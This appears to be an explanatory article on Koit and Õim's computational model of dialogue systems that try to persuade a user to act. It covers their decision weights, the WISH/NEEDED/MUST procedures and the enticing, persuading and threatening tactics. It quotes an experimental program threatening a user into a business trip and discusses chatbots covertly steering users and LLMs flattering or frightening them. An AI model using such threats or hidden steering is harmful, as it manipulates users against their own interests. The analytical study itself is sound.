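# How dialogue systems influence a user's reasoning toward an action: strategies, tactics and the risk of manipulation

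## What does it mean for a dialogue system to move someone toward an action?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or speech. Most dialogue systems help users do something they already want to do, such as book a flight or look up a bus timetable, so they have little need to argue. A smaller group is set up to get the user to decide to do something, such as take a trip, sign a petition or give money. Mare Koit, a computer scientist, and Haldur Õim, a linguist, both at the University of Tartu in Estonia, modelled this second kind of conversation and built the model into an experimental system.

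*Argumentation in the Agreement Negotiation Process* (Koit and Õim, 2004) includes one conversation with that system. The program speaks for an employer and asks whether the user would like to travel to Venice and conclude a contract there. The user refuses, citing a lack of experience. The program replies that the user can "press the right button at the right moment". The user then objects that the trip is useless, and the program responds with a threat that the boss knows a lot about the user and could use it. The user complains that the trip is too intense. The program answers that many people would like the user's job, and the user agrees to go.

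In Koit and Õim's description of such a conversation, the initiator A wants an action D done, and the partner B decides whether to do it. Here A is the program, B is the user and D is the trip, but the letters mark roles, so the program can also be B. A participant's communicative goal is what they want the conversation to bring about, and A's goal is for B to decide to do D.

An argument here is a statement A makes to change how much some feature of D matters to B. If A mentions the beautiful nature around Venice, A hopes to make the trip seem more pleasant. A assumes B already accepts that beautiful nature makes a trip pleasant, so A mentions only the nature. A counter-argument is a reason B gives for refusing to do D, and it also gives A information about B. The program's partner model is A's estimate of how B sees D, which may differ from B's actual view. Before the first refusal, this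 model included the assumption that B had whatever the trip required. The user's remark about experience showed that the assumption was wrong. The program corrected it and searched for a sentence to answer the remark.

### Other kinds of dialogue

People also answer each other's reasons when they bargain, quarrel or try to find out what is true. In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types, according to the starting situation, the overall goal of the dialogue and each participant's aims. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reprints the classification. The six types apply to the Venice trip roughly as follows.

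| Type | Starting situation | Goal of the dialogue | Example around the Venice trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by argument | A and B dispute whether contracts signed in person last longer |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | B will go in return for two days' leave |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Knowledge that all accept | The firm investigates why its last Venice contract failed |
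| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision | Colleagues work out together who should go |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Pass the knowledge on | B asks when the flight leaves |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | A provisional settling of the relationship | A and B blame each other for the last trip |

Walton later added a seventh type, discovery dialogue, and stressed that all seven are normative models that real conversations need not match exactly. Real conversations mix the types and move between them.

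A conversation can begin as a request for information and become an attempt to persuade. In *From Study of Human-human Dialogues to Reasoning Model*, Koit and Õim describe a recorded call to a travel agency. The client asks how long a ski trip to Austria lasts, what an apartment would cost and whether the price includes skis. The agent gathers that the price is a problem and brings up Swedish resorts, which have better prices and decent accommodation. She adds that the client can get the feel of it there first and go to Austria later. From then on the agent is A, the participant who wants the other to act, although the client placed the call. She is still giving information, but she now chooses it with the aim of getting the client to book.

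Walton and Macagno accept such a shift if the second dialogue helps the first or if both parties agree on the new goal. They consider it fallacious if one party changes the type of dialogue to pursue a private end. The Swedish offer could be acceptable, since it addresses the client's worry about price. It would be harder to justify a chatbot quietly steering a user toward a purchase when the user consults it for facts.

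*Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) defines negotiation as an attempt by parties with conflicting interests, who nonetheless want to cooperate, to agree on "the division of scarce resources", which can be goods, services, time or money. The Venice exchange differs from such bargaining because A makes no concession and the terms of the trip never change, so B can only accept or refuse. The distinction is not sharp, however, because the paper also allows threats and promises inside a negotiation, as when a manager promises a raise, or threatens to fire people, to get a project finished by a short deadline. The program's last two replies come close to such promises and threats.

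Persuasion is the nearest of the six types, but scholars have disagreed about whether it covers actions. Walton and Macagno describe a persuasion dialogue as an attempt to convince someone that a thesis is true, and on a strict reading this excludes a conversation about whether to go to Venice. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* notes that Walton's own books differ on this point, since one from 1998 seems to exclude actions and one from 2006 includes a dispute about whether tipping is a good policy. The paper argues for including actions, partly because people ordinarily speak of persuading someone to do something. It holds that persuasion can concern either side of the distinction it thinks matters, which comes from the philosopher John Searle. People reasoning about what is the case try to fit their beliefs to the world, while people reasoning about what to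 do try to make the world fit their desires.

Persuading someone to act is harder to separate from deliberating with them. Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, observe that researchers often conflate the two because both use similar speech acts. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* illustrates the difference with three people choosing a restaurant. In one version, Harry wants Thai food and answers the others' objections about distance, cost and health until they give way. In the other, the three have the same underlying views and use many of the same arguments, but they first agree on what the group wants from the evening and end up at an Italian restaurant because it is closer. A deliberating group judges the options by a standard it builds together, while a listener being persuaded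 judges them by their own preferences and may ignore what the persuader wants.

Koit and Õim's program follows the persuasion pattern, since it bases its arguments on what B is likely to find pleasant, useful or burdensome. But an observer may be unable to tell the type of dialogue from the sentences alone, and the participants may understand it differently. For example, a user may believe that a chatbot is helping them weigh their options when its operator has instructed it to secure a particular choice.

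### Why "agreement negotiation"

Koit and Õim call their case "agreement negotiation", an odd name for a conversation in which the parties divide nothing and only B has a decision to make. The term goes back at least to their *Dialogue Management in the Agreement Negotiation Process*, where it already means a dialogue in which A tries to get B to agree to carry out D. They defend both words in their fuller account of the model, *A computational model of argumentation in agreement negotiation processes*. "Agreement" means that B agrees to do D, even if B doesn't come to share A's general view of the matter. "Negotiation" means that the participants discuss D before the decision, so an order that B obeys without discussion would not count. They consider whether D is an acceptable goal, what resources it takes and what smaller steps it involves.

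The defence of the second word is rather weak, because discussion also comes before the decision in deliberation. Kirchev and colleagues' term, "action persuasion", would describe the case better.

The name also covers two different situations. Koit's *Developing a Model of Agreement Negotiation Dialogue* calls the dialogue a "debate" if A and B have conflicting goals, and one of them wins. If they share the goal, they look together for arguments that support it and ways around the obstacles. (Walton and Macagno use "debate" differently, for a contest in front of a third party.) The Venice user's first objection, the lack of experience, could come from someone who would like to go, while the second, that the trip has no use, sounds more like someone who would not.

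### From belief to action

Koit and Õim start from the belief-desire-intention model, a well-known account of how an agent comes to act, developed by the philosopher Michael Bratman. The slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quote a definition by Bratman of practical reasoning as weighing considerations for and against competing options, in light of what the agent cares about and believes. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the agent's information about the world, desires as its motivation, and intentions as the course of action it has chosen. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues point out in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* that a traveller who misses a train can recover because they know where they are and remember their destination. Intentions add stability. Bratman claimed that rational agents concentrate on what they already intend and tend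 not to fully consider options that conflict with it. So a persuader can work on B's beliefs ("you are able to do this") or motives ("you would enjoy it"), but both may fail if B has already made other plans.

Rao and Georgeff report that decision theorists doubt whether an agent needs all three parts of the model, while researchers from sociology and distributed AI doubt whether three are enough. Koit and Õim are closer to the second group. They argue that "desire" lumps together motives that work differently. B may find the trip pleasant, may judge it useful for another goal, or may go to avoid being punished for refusing. Their model separates these motives, gives them numerical weights and compares the weights in a fixed order. They want it to capture the "naïve theory" that ordinary people use to predict and influence one another's decisions, and do not present it as scientific psychology.

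The same picture helps to separate a change of attitude from a change of behaviour. B's attitude is how B evaluates D, B's behaviour is what B goes on to do, and the intention is somewhere between them. *Changing of Participants' Attitudes in Argument-based Negotiation* (Koit, 2019) examines how arguments may change attitudes toward an action, but the researcher can analyse only people's wording and cannot observe their attitudes directly. The Venice conversation has a similar limit. It ends with the user announcing a decision, "Well, I'll go", but the user picked that sentence from a list and there was no trip.

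People's attitudes can change without their behaviour changing, and their behaviour can change without their attitudes changing. Someone may come to think well of a charity and never give it anything. When threatened, B agrees to travel but still finds the trip as useless and tiring as before. Anyone who tests persuasion on real people therefore needs two measurements. The attitude effect is the change that a conversation causes in what people say they think. The behavioural effect is the change it causes in what they do. Measuring either effect requires a control group of comparable people who did not have the conversation, because some people would have signed or donated anyway.

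### From stored sentences to free text

The program behind the Venice exchange could not compose its own sentences. In the first version, both the program and the user chose from lists of ready-made Estonian sentences, which Koit and Õim had sorted by function, such as making D seem more useful or playing down its harm. Explicit rules determined which list the program used next. It could use each sentence only once and gave up when it had no suitable ones left. A second version let the user type freely and searched the text for key words and phrases, but the program still took its replies from a file. Each new topic needed a new set of sentences, and the 2014 account of the system mentions two topics, a business trip and a switch to vegetarian food. The replies did not always fit what the user had said. For example, when a user said they had no proper dresses for the trip, the program answered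 that three other people would be coming along.

Such a system is clumsy but easy to inspect. If it threatens a user, a programmer can find the stored sentence, the state of the partner model at that moment and the rule that selected the threat, and change any of them.

A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. It writes each reply afresh, on almost any topic, and can respond to an objection that nobody foresaw. Any skill it has at persuading comes from this training, rather than from rules of persuasion, a stock of arguments or a table of the user's values written by its developers. An operator uses that skill by giving the model an instruction in plain language, for example to get the user to sign a petition and to stress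 the benefits. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers gave chatbots similar instructions to try to move real people to act.

Such an instruction sets a goal and perhaps a technique, but leaves the wording to the model. It can produce different arguments with different users, and the model may flatter or frighten someone even though the operator asked for neither. Someone who wants to know why the model produced one argument rather than another can read the instruction and the conversation, but will not find a written rule that determined the choice.

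## How can a decision to act be written as a step-by-step procedure?

Koit and Õim's program contains written rules, which start from a model of how B decides whether to do D. B gives numbers to the good and bad sides of D, adds some of them together, compares the totals in a fixed order and decides yes or no. A can predict B's answer before asking by guessing B's numbers and running the same comparisons.

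### Nine weights

An aspect is a feature of D that counts for or against it, and its weight is a number that measures how much it counts. Three of the model's nine weights can only be 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and the other six are amounts that can be any whole number from zero up. The last column of the table shows what the program assumed about its user at the start of a conversation about the Venice trip that Koit and Õim published in 2000.

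| Weight | Kind | What it records | Venice, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes or no | Whether B has what D requires | 1 |
| Pleasant | Amount | How much B would enjoy D or its consequences | 10 |
| Unpleasant | Amount | How much B would dislike them | 4 |
| Useful | Amount | How far D helps B toward a goal | 0 |
| Harmful | Amount | How far D keeps B from a goal | 10 |
| Obligatory | Yes or no | Whether B has a duty to do D | 1 |
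| Prohibited | Yes or no | Whether a rule or a superior forbids D | 0 |
| Punishment for doing | Amount | The penalty if B does a prohibited D | 0 |
| Punishment for not doing | Amount | The penalty if B fails to do an obligatory D | 6 |

Some of these words have a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. According to *A computational model of argumentation in agreement negotiation processes*, pleasantness is an emotional reaction rooted in the senses, while usefulness is a judgement that B makes from beliefs about goals. For example, an early flight is unpleasant, but a trip that makes B miss an exam is harmful. A duty or prohibition comes from a social norm or from someone with power over B. A punishment is something another person does to B for ignoring a duty or prohibition, so a hangover is not a punishment. Resources include money, time and inner resources such as skill.

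How to set the amounts is less clear. In the same paper, Koit and Õim suggest counting arguments in the simplest case. Someone who likes both cinema and history has two reasons to enjoy a historical film, so its pleasantness is 2. Adjectives such as "delightful", "acceptable" and "repulsive" also seem to form a scale, but Koit and Õim acknowledge that putting numbers on them would take empirical studies. Their program generated its first guess about the user at random, within limits that made persuasion look promising.

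### Three ways to begin

In the model, B starts to reason about D for one of three reasons. B may wish to do D (pleasant is greater than unpleasant), need D for some further goal (useful is greater than harmful), or have to do D (obligatory is 1). Each reason has its own reasoning procedure, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons. Koit and Õim call these procedures WISH, NEEDED and MUST.

Koit and Õim think a private person typically begins with the wish, while an official or a group with a set task typically begins with the need or the duty. Koit later fixed an order for the individual, B, who tries WISH first, moves to NEEDED if WISH cannot start or ends in a refusal, and then tries MUST.

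### The ten steps of WISH

Koit and Õim printed WISH in 2013 with the same ten steps as in 2000. It starts only if pleasant is greater than unpleasant.

1. Does B have the resources? If not, B refuses.
2. Is pleasant greater than unpleasant + harmful? If not, B goes to step 6.
3. Is D prohibited? If not, B does D.
4. Is pleasant greater than unpleasant + harmful + punishment for doing? If so, B does D.
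5. Does adding useful to pleasant make that side the greater? If so, B does D. If not, B refuses.
6. Is pleasant + useful greater than unpleasant + harmful? If so, B goes to step 9.
7. Is D obligatory? If not, B refuses.
8. Does adding punishment for not doing to pleasant + useful bring the total above unpleasant + harmful? If so, B does D. If not, B refuses.
9. Is D prohibited? If not, B does D.
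10. Is pleasant + useful still greater once punishment for doing joins unpleasant + harmful? If so, B does D. If not, B refuses.

For the Venice user, pleasant (10) is greater than unpleasant (4), so WISH can start, and the user has the resources. At step 2, 10 is less than 4 + 10, so the procedure moves to step 6. Usefulness could add to the positive side there, but it is 0. Because the trip is obligatory, step 7 leads to step 8, which adds the punishment for refusing (6) to the positive side. The positive total is 10 + 0 + 6 = 16 and the negative total is 4 + 10 = 14, so the model predicts that the user will go.

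The user decides to go by a narrow margin. If pleasantness were 9, the totals would be 15 and 14, and the user would still go. If it were 8, the totals would tie at 14 and the user would refuse, because step 8 requires the positive side to be strictly greater. WISH can still start when pleasantness is 8, so the model would then describe someone who likes the idea of the trip but turns it down.

The user's agreement to do D also depends on the punishment for refusing. Koit and Õim present the conversation that follows as an example of enticing, in which A stresses what is pleasant about D. But without that punishment, this user would agree only if the pleasantness of D were at least 15.

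The decision itself doesn't need all ten steps. Usefulness is never negative, so anyone who passes the test in step 2 would also pass the one in step 6, and anyone who passes step 4 would pass step 5. Deleting steps 2 to 5 and sending B straight from step 1 to step 6 would give the same answer for every possible set of weights. The extra steps represent an order of thought. Koit and Õim hold that a person who finds D pleasant enough next looks for harm and punishment, and only then for further benefits. This order helps A, who has to guess where B's reasoning turned toward a refusal.

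WISH also has no step that weighs the punishment for refusing to act against the punishment for acting, although an action can be both obligatory and prohibited. For example, a boss may order an employee to drive a van without the required licence. If there is more against driving than for it at step 6, the employee goes on to steps 7 and 8, which cover what the boss will do if the employee refuses but not what the police will do if the employee drives.

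### NEEDED, MUST and a procedure for forbidden actions

Koit and Õim published the NEEDED procedure in 2004. It starts if the action D is more useful than harmful, and B again refuses if the resources are missing. B then checks whether D is more pleasant than unpleasant. If it is, B does D unless something forbids it, in which case B makes the comparison in step 10 of WISH. If D is not more pleasant than unpleasant, B refuses unless D is obligatory, in which case B makes the comparison in step 8 of WISH.

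Oddly, the last rule can make B refuse an action however useful it is. Suppose a visit to the dentist has usefulness 9, harmfulness 0, pleasantness 0 and unpleasantness 1, and nobody obliges B to go. B refuses, and would refuse even if the usefulness were 900. The other two procedures cannot lead B to go either, because B has neither a wish nor a duty to do so. This is hard to reconcile with Koit and Õim's aim of treating usefulness as a motive separate from desire.

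It is unlikely to be a misprint, because Koit, Roosmaa and Õim give the same sequence in *Knowledge Representation for Human-Machine Interaction* (2009). They also say that if B refuses at this point, A should stress the pleasant side of D or play down the unpleasant side. But people go to the dentist without anyone making it more pleasant, and NEEDED would allow for this if it included the comparison in step 6 of WISH.

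In 2019, Koit partly fixed the problem by letting WISH also start when an action is as pleasant as it is unpleasant. B can now decide to renew a passport, which is useful but neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The patient still doesn't go to the dentist, because the visit is more unpleasant than pleasant.

Koit and Õim say only that the structure of MUST is analogous and that some steps differ. It starts if obligatory is 1. In 2000 they ran it on a second Venice user, with resources 1, pleasant 10, unpleasant 4, useful 4, harmful 6 and a punishment of 8 for not going, and the answer was yes.

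That conversation also contains a clue to the missing steps. When the user complained that the trip was too intense, pleasantness was at 0, usefulness at 4 and the punishment at 10. The program raised unpleasantness to 14, the sum of the three. In the first Venice conversation, it moved each disputed weight just far enough to change the answer to no. If it did the same here, MUST compares those three weights with unpleasantness alone and leaves out the harm. Someone under orders would then comply more readily than step 8 of WISH predicts.

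*Developing a Formal Model of Argumentation-based Dialogue* (Koit, 2016) adds three mirror-image triggers for reasoning about not doing D: NO-WISH, NOT-NEEDED and NOT-ALLOWED. It gives the steps for NOT-ALLOWED, which applies when D is prohibited. After checking the resources, B asks whether the pleasantness of D outweighs its unpleasantness, then whether it also outweighs the punishment, and then the harm as well. B refuses as soon as one answer is no. B considers usefulness only after pleasantness has outweighed everything on the other side, so usefulness can never change the decision.

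Because of this, the same weights can lead to different decisions. Suppose a walker is considering a closed cliff path that is scenic and the quickest way to the station. The weights are 5 for pleasant, 2 for unpleasant, 10 for useful, 0 for harmful and 4 for the fine. If the walker starts from the wish, step 5 of WISH compares 15 with 6 and the walker takes the path. If the walker starts from the prohibition, NOT-ALLOWED compares 5 with 6 and the walker turns back. A persuader who could choose which question the walker asks first could therefore change the decision without changing any weight.

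### What makes the theory "naive"

The "naive theory" behind the model is people's everyday picture of how others decide, not a finding of psychology. Koit and Õim add in *Modelling Debates on the Computer* (2014) that people build such folk theories for every important field of their experience. A folk theory contains beliefs and images, and rules for using them. The idea comes from cultural anthropology and from Theory Theory, the view in psychology that people understand one another's minds through an informal theory.

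Koit names some scientific alternatives to the folk theory, including the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological account of when people think arguments through and when they rely on surface cues. She prefers the folk theory because people in conversation don't normally start from a scientific one.

The theory includes several principles about what people prefer. People want pleasant states and avoid unpleasant ones, they prefer a more pleasant state to a less pleasant one, and they strive harder the more pleasant they imagine the result to be. They act only if they expect to gain something pleasant or useful, or to avoid something unpleasant or harmful. They consider inner motives (wishes and needs) before outer ones (duties and prohibitions). If inner and outer motives conflict and are equally strong, people follow the inner ones.

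For the Venice user with a pleasantness of 8, the inner motives come to 8 − 14 = −6, so they oppose the trip by 6, while the threatened punishment favours it by 6. Step 8 of WISH resolves a tie in favour of the inner motives, so the user refuses.

With prohibitions, however, the procedure breaks the tie rule, because WISH resolves ties in favour of doing nothing. Suppose D has a pleasantness of 10, an unpleasantness of 4 and a punishment of 6 for doing it, and all the other amounts are 0. The inner motives favour D by 6 and the punishment opposes it by 6, so by the tie rule B should do D. But steps 4 and 5 both compare 10 with 10, and B refuses.

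Calling the theory naive also affects what would count as evidence for it. If it describes how people think others decide, a researcher could test it by asking people to predict other people's choices. The predictions would not have to be right. But for the program to work as intended, the theory must also be true of its user, whom Koit and Õim describe as deciding by "normal human reasoning which we are trying to model". A program that relied on a common but mistaken theory of decision-making would misidentify why people refuse.

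### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Koit and Õim do not claim that the three procedures cover every kind of reasoning behind human action. In *Conversational Agent in Argumentation* (2011), Koit calls the wider model of argument "a coarse approximation to real human argumentation", though the example she gives is that the model leaves no room for side questions.

The model adds pleasure and punishment on a single scale. With 14 points against a trip to Venice, a user with a pleasantness of 16 and nothing to fear goes, and so does a user with a pleasantness of 5 who faces a punishment of 11. Both have a total of 16, although the first is looking forward to the trip and the second is mainly afraid of the boss.

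*A computational model of argumentation in agreement negotiation processes* treats the weights as numbers that can be added "for simplicity's sake", but notes that people do not reason with numbers. Koit and Õim's other papers suggest using fuzzy sets or fuzzy logic instead, so that a trip can be pleasant to some degree without an exact score. That would make the weights less precise, but it would not explain why fear and enjoyment belong on the same scale.

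Other researchers had already raised doubts about a single scale. *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions* (1994) uses one measure of utility for how much a listener wants to act, but calls such a simple measure problematic because people in real dialogues judge actions in many different ways. Traum and Allen (1994), in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, separate obligations from desires. In their account, desires determine how attractive an action is, obligations determine whether it is permissible, and an obligation should generally take precedence over what the agent already intends to do.

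Koit and Õim cite Traum and Allen as a precedent for including obligations, but treat obligations very differently. In WISH, a duty adds nothing to the case for D beyond the punishment for neglecting it. If the other weights are against keeping an unenforceable promise, WISH can lead B to keep it only if B counts the guilt of breaking it as a punishment, which doesn't fit the definition because a punishment must come from another person. In NEEDED, a duty can matter even without a punishment, because it lets B reach a comparison that B would otherwise never make. The dentist's patient would go if the visit were obligatory, even with no penalty for staying away, because 9 is greater than 1.

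The aspects also overlap. A fine is a punishment, but it is also harmful because it takes money that B needs for other goals. If B enters the loss as 5 under both headings, step 10 counts 10 points against D for a single fine. Koit and Õim acknowledge that a useful result is in some sense pleasant and that punishment is unpleasant, but they do not discuss the overlap further. Koit replies that the model does not assume that the aspects are independent. Dependence alone is not a problem, but the sums are valid only if B counts each consequence once, and the model has no rule to ensure this.

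The procedures also don't include probabilities. The punishment of 6 for refusing to go to Venice counts in full whether the boss is certain to impose it or has a one-in-ten chance of finding out. B can't scale it down to 0.6 in the second case because the weights have to be whole numbers. Koit and Õim describe the program's beliefs as pieces of knowledge with a reliability below 1, but none of the comparisons they print use that reliability.

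More recent work on how people infer one another's beliefs and goals focuses on uncertainty. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a system that uses a large language model to turn a verbal description of a situation into a set of possible beliefs, goals, rewards and costs for the person in it. The system starts by treating these possibilities as equally likely, and it assumes that the person pursues goals efficiently and keeps costs down. Koit and Õim's model, by contrast, gives A a single estimate of each weight and doesn't represent how uncertain that estimate is.

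Finally, each procedure considers one action at a time and ends in yes or no, while people often choose between several actions. Koit and Õim reply that they could partly deal with competing wishes by adding a general principle that people prefer the more pleasant of two pleasant situations, and they see no major difficulty in doing so. They measure the strength of a wish by subtracting the action's unpleasantness from its pleasantness. But suppose the Venice user could instead spend the weekend at home, with a pleasantness of 5 and nothing against it. The wish to go to Venice has a strength of 10 − 4 = 6 and the wish to stay home has a strength of 5, so by this principle the user would choose Venice, although going would do them 10 points of harm and staying would do none.

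## What is the difference between a strategy and a tactic?

In Koit and Õim's model, one reasoning procedure predicts whether B will agree to do D, and two more procedures guide what A says. A communicative strategy is the overall procedure a participant follows to reach the communicative goal, including when to change tactic and when to give up. A communicative tactic is a procedure for producing the next turn by trying to influence one kind of motive.

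Suppose the program tells the Venice user that they can meet interesting people there, and then that Italy has many nice men. Both sentences belong to one tactic, which appeals to the user's enjoyment. If the program then warns that refusing will harm the user's reputation, it has changed tactics but still follows the same strategy.

### How the distinction formed

Koit's *Constructing a Model of Dialog* (1988) uses the word "strategy" but not "tactic", and its examples of strategies are threatening, scaring, tempting and convincing. It defines a strategy as a procedure that determines which communicative acts a speaker chooses, such as explaining or giving information. The speaker first identifies which of the partner's beliefs, assessments and wishes matter for the action the speaker wants the partner to take, and whether to raise or lower each one. The speaker then picks one as the immediate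 target and works out how to change it.

A wish is difficult to change because A can influence it only indirectly. A can describe the good consequences of D, which Koit called alluring or cajoling, or can tell B that the resources are available, which she called convincing. These were "substrategies" within the larger strategy. Threatening was another. Koit described it as explaining how bad the negative consequences of D are, but that would discourage B from doing D. She probably meant the consequences of not doing D, since she had already named B's ignorance of these as an obstacle.

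By 2000, Koit and Õim were using "strategy" more broadly, to mean a basic type of communication, such as exchanging information, making small talk, or directive dialogue, in which one party tries to get the other to act. Enticing, persuading and threatening became tactics within the directive strategy. They acknowledged that their "tactic" was closer to what some other researchers called a strategy. But they also presented "the communicative strategy" as a list of steps, so the word already meant both a type of conversation and a procedure for conducting one.

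In 2004 Koit and Õim defined a strategy as an algorithm that a participant uses to achieve a goal in interaction, and they kept this definition in 2013 and 2014. A tactic, in *A computational model of argumentation in agreement negotiation processes* (2014), is an algorithm for choosing A's next argument after a refusal. This is close to what Koit had called a strategy in 1988. The later papers add a higher-level procedure that chooses among the tactics and decides when to stop. The older usage also appears in the background section of the 2014 paper, which lists luring, persuading and threatening as "reasoning-influencing strategies".

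### The strategy loop

Koit and Õim's strategy for A has six steps in the version of 2000, and they printed the same steps in 2013.

1. A chooses a tactic.
2. A uses the tactic to produce a first turn, which tells B what A wants.
3. If B has agreed to do D, A has reached the goal and stops.
4. If A decides to give up, the conversation ends without agreement.
5. A either keeps the tactic or chooses a new one.
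6. A uses the current tactic to produce another turn and returns to step 3.

*Communicative Strategy in a Formal Model of Dispute* (Koit, 2015) added another way for the loop to end, in which B postpones the decision. A has then not reached the goal but may still reach it in a later conversation.

The loop doesn't specify how A chooses a tactic. Koit and Õim described a method in 2000, using a conversation between two programs. A first runs WISH on the partner model and entices B if the procedure predicts agreement. If it predicts refusal, A runs NEEDED and persuades B if that predicts agreement. If NEEDED also predicts refusal, A runs MUST and threatens B if that predicts agreement. If all three predict refusal, A abandons the goal. Each time B refuses, A corrects the partner model and makes the predictions again.

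This order makes threatening a last resort, but the program did not always follow it with users. One of the Venice conversations from 2000 begins with the threatening tactic ("You must travel to Venice"). WISH predicts that this user will go, because the weights the program assumed for the user total 14 for the trip and 10 against it, and nothing prohibits the trip. By Koit and Õim's order, the program should have enticed this user. According to the 2014 paper, the program could choose its first tactic at random.

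A designer who adopts the loop also has to decide how many refusals are enough before the program gives up. The conversation that began with a threat ended when none of the three procedures predicted a yes any longer, and the program said it was sorry. In a 2014 conversation about a trip to Venice, the program gave up sooner, without trying to persuade or threaten the user. She had said that her husband would be unfaithful while she was abroad, and the program had no sentences left to play down this harm or make the trip sound more pleasant. Koit's 2015 version even allows a participant to give up with arguments still unused.

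B has a strategy too. In 2013 Koit and Õim distinguished attack strategies, in which a participant presses their own goal on the partner, from defence strategies, in which the participant avoids taking on the partner's goal. The six steps above are an attack. In 2015 Koit gave B a similar loop with the opposite goal, but she now called attack and defence "tactics" rather than strategies. B attacks by taking the initiative and arguing against D. A can then switch to defence, answering B's objections without promoting D any further.

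The change of label is unfortunate because attack and defence describe who is pressing whom, while enticing, persuading and threatening describe the motive a speaker appeals to. For example, a sales clerk can stress a course's usefulness both when pressing for a sale and when answering a customer's complaints.

### What each tactic does

Each of A's three tactics has a "title aspect", the aspect of D that A tries to change first, and is meant to start B on a particular reasoning procedure. The examples come from the program's conversations about Venice and about becoming a vegetarian.

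| Tactic | Title aspect | Procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enticing | Pleasantness of D | WISH | "You can meet interesting people." |
| Persuading | Usefulness of D | NEEDED | "Doctors argue for vegetarian food." |
| Threatening | Punishment for not doing D | MUST | "Refusing will be harmful for your reputation." |

The persuading tactic is narrower than persuasion in the everyday sense, which covers all three rows. One sentence in the 2014 paper mistakenly pairs threatening with NEEDED instead of MUST. The same paragraph connects the three tactics with all three procedures, and Koit and Õim paired threatening with MUST in 2004.

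In 2000 they also mentioned ordering, in which A appeals to B's obligations without naming a punishment, but left it out of their count of the tactics. A can do little by ordering in this model, because obligation is a yes-or-no weight and A can't strengthen a duty that B already accepts.

Koit and Õim wrote out the enticing tactic in 2000 as a series of checks that A makes after a refusal.

1. If B lacks the resources, A points out that they are available or that B can get them.
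2. If B sees more harm in D than A assumed, A plays down the harm.
3. If D is obligatory and B fears the punishment for refusing less than A assumed, A presents an argument about that punishment.
4. If D is prohibited and B fears the punishment for doing it more than A assumed, A plays down that punishment.
5. If B finds D more unpleasant than A assumed, A plays down the unpleasantness.
6. A stresses what is pleasant about D.

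As printed, step 3 has A "decrease the weight of the punishment". That would work against A, because the punishment for refusing is a reason to do D. "Increase" makes sense, but it also makes a threat part of the enticing tactic, because A gives B more reason to worry about the boss if B is not worried enough.

Pleasantness is last in the list, so B's objections largely determine what A talks about. In one of the conversations from 2000, the user complains that the trip is too intense. The program is trying to entice the user at this point, but it tries to make the trip less unpleasant by replying that the company will pay all the expenses. The checks compare B's actual weights with A's estimates, so A has to infer from the wording of B's refusal which estimate was wrong.

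The list also has no check for a user who finds D less useful than A assumed, even though WISH counts usefulness in favour of D. A can respond only by stressing what is pleasant about D. In the 2004 Venice dialogue, the program switched to threatening when the user objected that the trip had no use.

It is unclear whether A stops at the first check that applies or can make several points in one turn. The persuading tactic, which Koit and Õim wrote out in 2004, is clearer about this, since A answers B's objection and then adds an argument for the usefulness of D. A also weighs each objection against that usefulness. For example, if B lacks the money for a training course, A argues that B could get the money and that the course is worth more than what it would take to get it. This tactic has no step that raises the punishment for refusing.

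### Communicative space

The same argument can be acceptable from a friend and offensive from a stranger. Koit and Õim try to capture this with communicative space, a set of scales that describe the relation between the speakers. In 2018 Koit, in *Modelling Attitudes of Dialogue Participants*, listed seven of them:

- dominant to submissive
- familiar to remote
- collaborative to confrontational
- polite to impolite
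- personal to impersonal
- friendly to hostile
- peaceful to vehement

Each scale has three values: −1, 0 (neutral) and +1. A speaker's values on all the scales define a point in the space. The two speakers can be at different points, as when a boss is angry and a subordinate stays friendly, and each speaker's point can change during the conversation.

One telephone call that Koit analysed in 2015 contains such a move. A sales clerk rings the head of a furniture shop to offer training courses, and she answers in a friendly tone. When he names his company and asks whether she knows it, she says no and her tone turns unfriendly. Koit records this as a jump to −1 for social distance, cooperation and friendliness (in her 2015 version, −1 for social distance meant "far"). The clerk remains polite and cooperative and keeps stressing how useful the courses are, without success.

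In the model, A's choice of tactic depends on the point in communicative space, but Koit and Õim do not give a rule for which tactic fits which point. Seven scales with three values each produce 2,187 possible points. The papers mainly discuss which tactics are open to people in official roles, such as travel agents and sales clerks, who may not threaten a customer. In the 2014 paper, a sales clerk may persuade or entice, but in 2015 Koit excludes enticing as well.

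In the 2004 version of the loop, A chose a tactic and then a point in communicative space. Koit reversed these two steps in 2015, which makes more sense if the tactic is supposed to depend on the point.

A program would also have to work out its user's position on each scale. In Koit's telephone calls, the clues included interruptions, a raised voice and the choice between the singular and plural Estonian words for "you". Only the choice of "you" would be available in a typed conversation. Koit found rating written dialogues difficult and subjective, even with only three values per scale. She also noted that the scales overlap, since a dominant speaker usually keeps more distance.

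By 2018 the program still did not use communicative space. It could threaten a user if its weights favoured doing so, but it had no way to check whether its relationship with the user made a threat acceptable.

### Rival uses of the two words

Other researchers distinguish strategies from tactics differently, or use only one of the words. The 2004 programme of CMNA, a workshop on computational models of natural argument, lists the poster "Persuasion Strategies in Dialogue" by Guido Boella, Joris Hulstijn and Leendert van der Torre. According to Koit and Õim's summary, it describes three strategies for influencing behaviour: command, convincing and suggestion. Each works on a different mental attitude and suits a different social setting. A command, for instance, requires authority over the other person.

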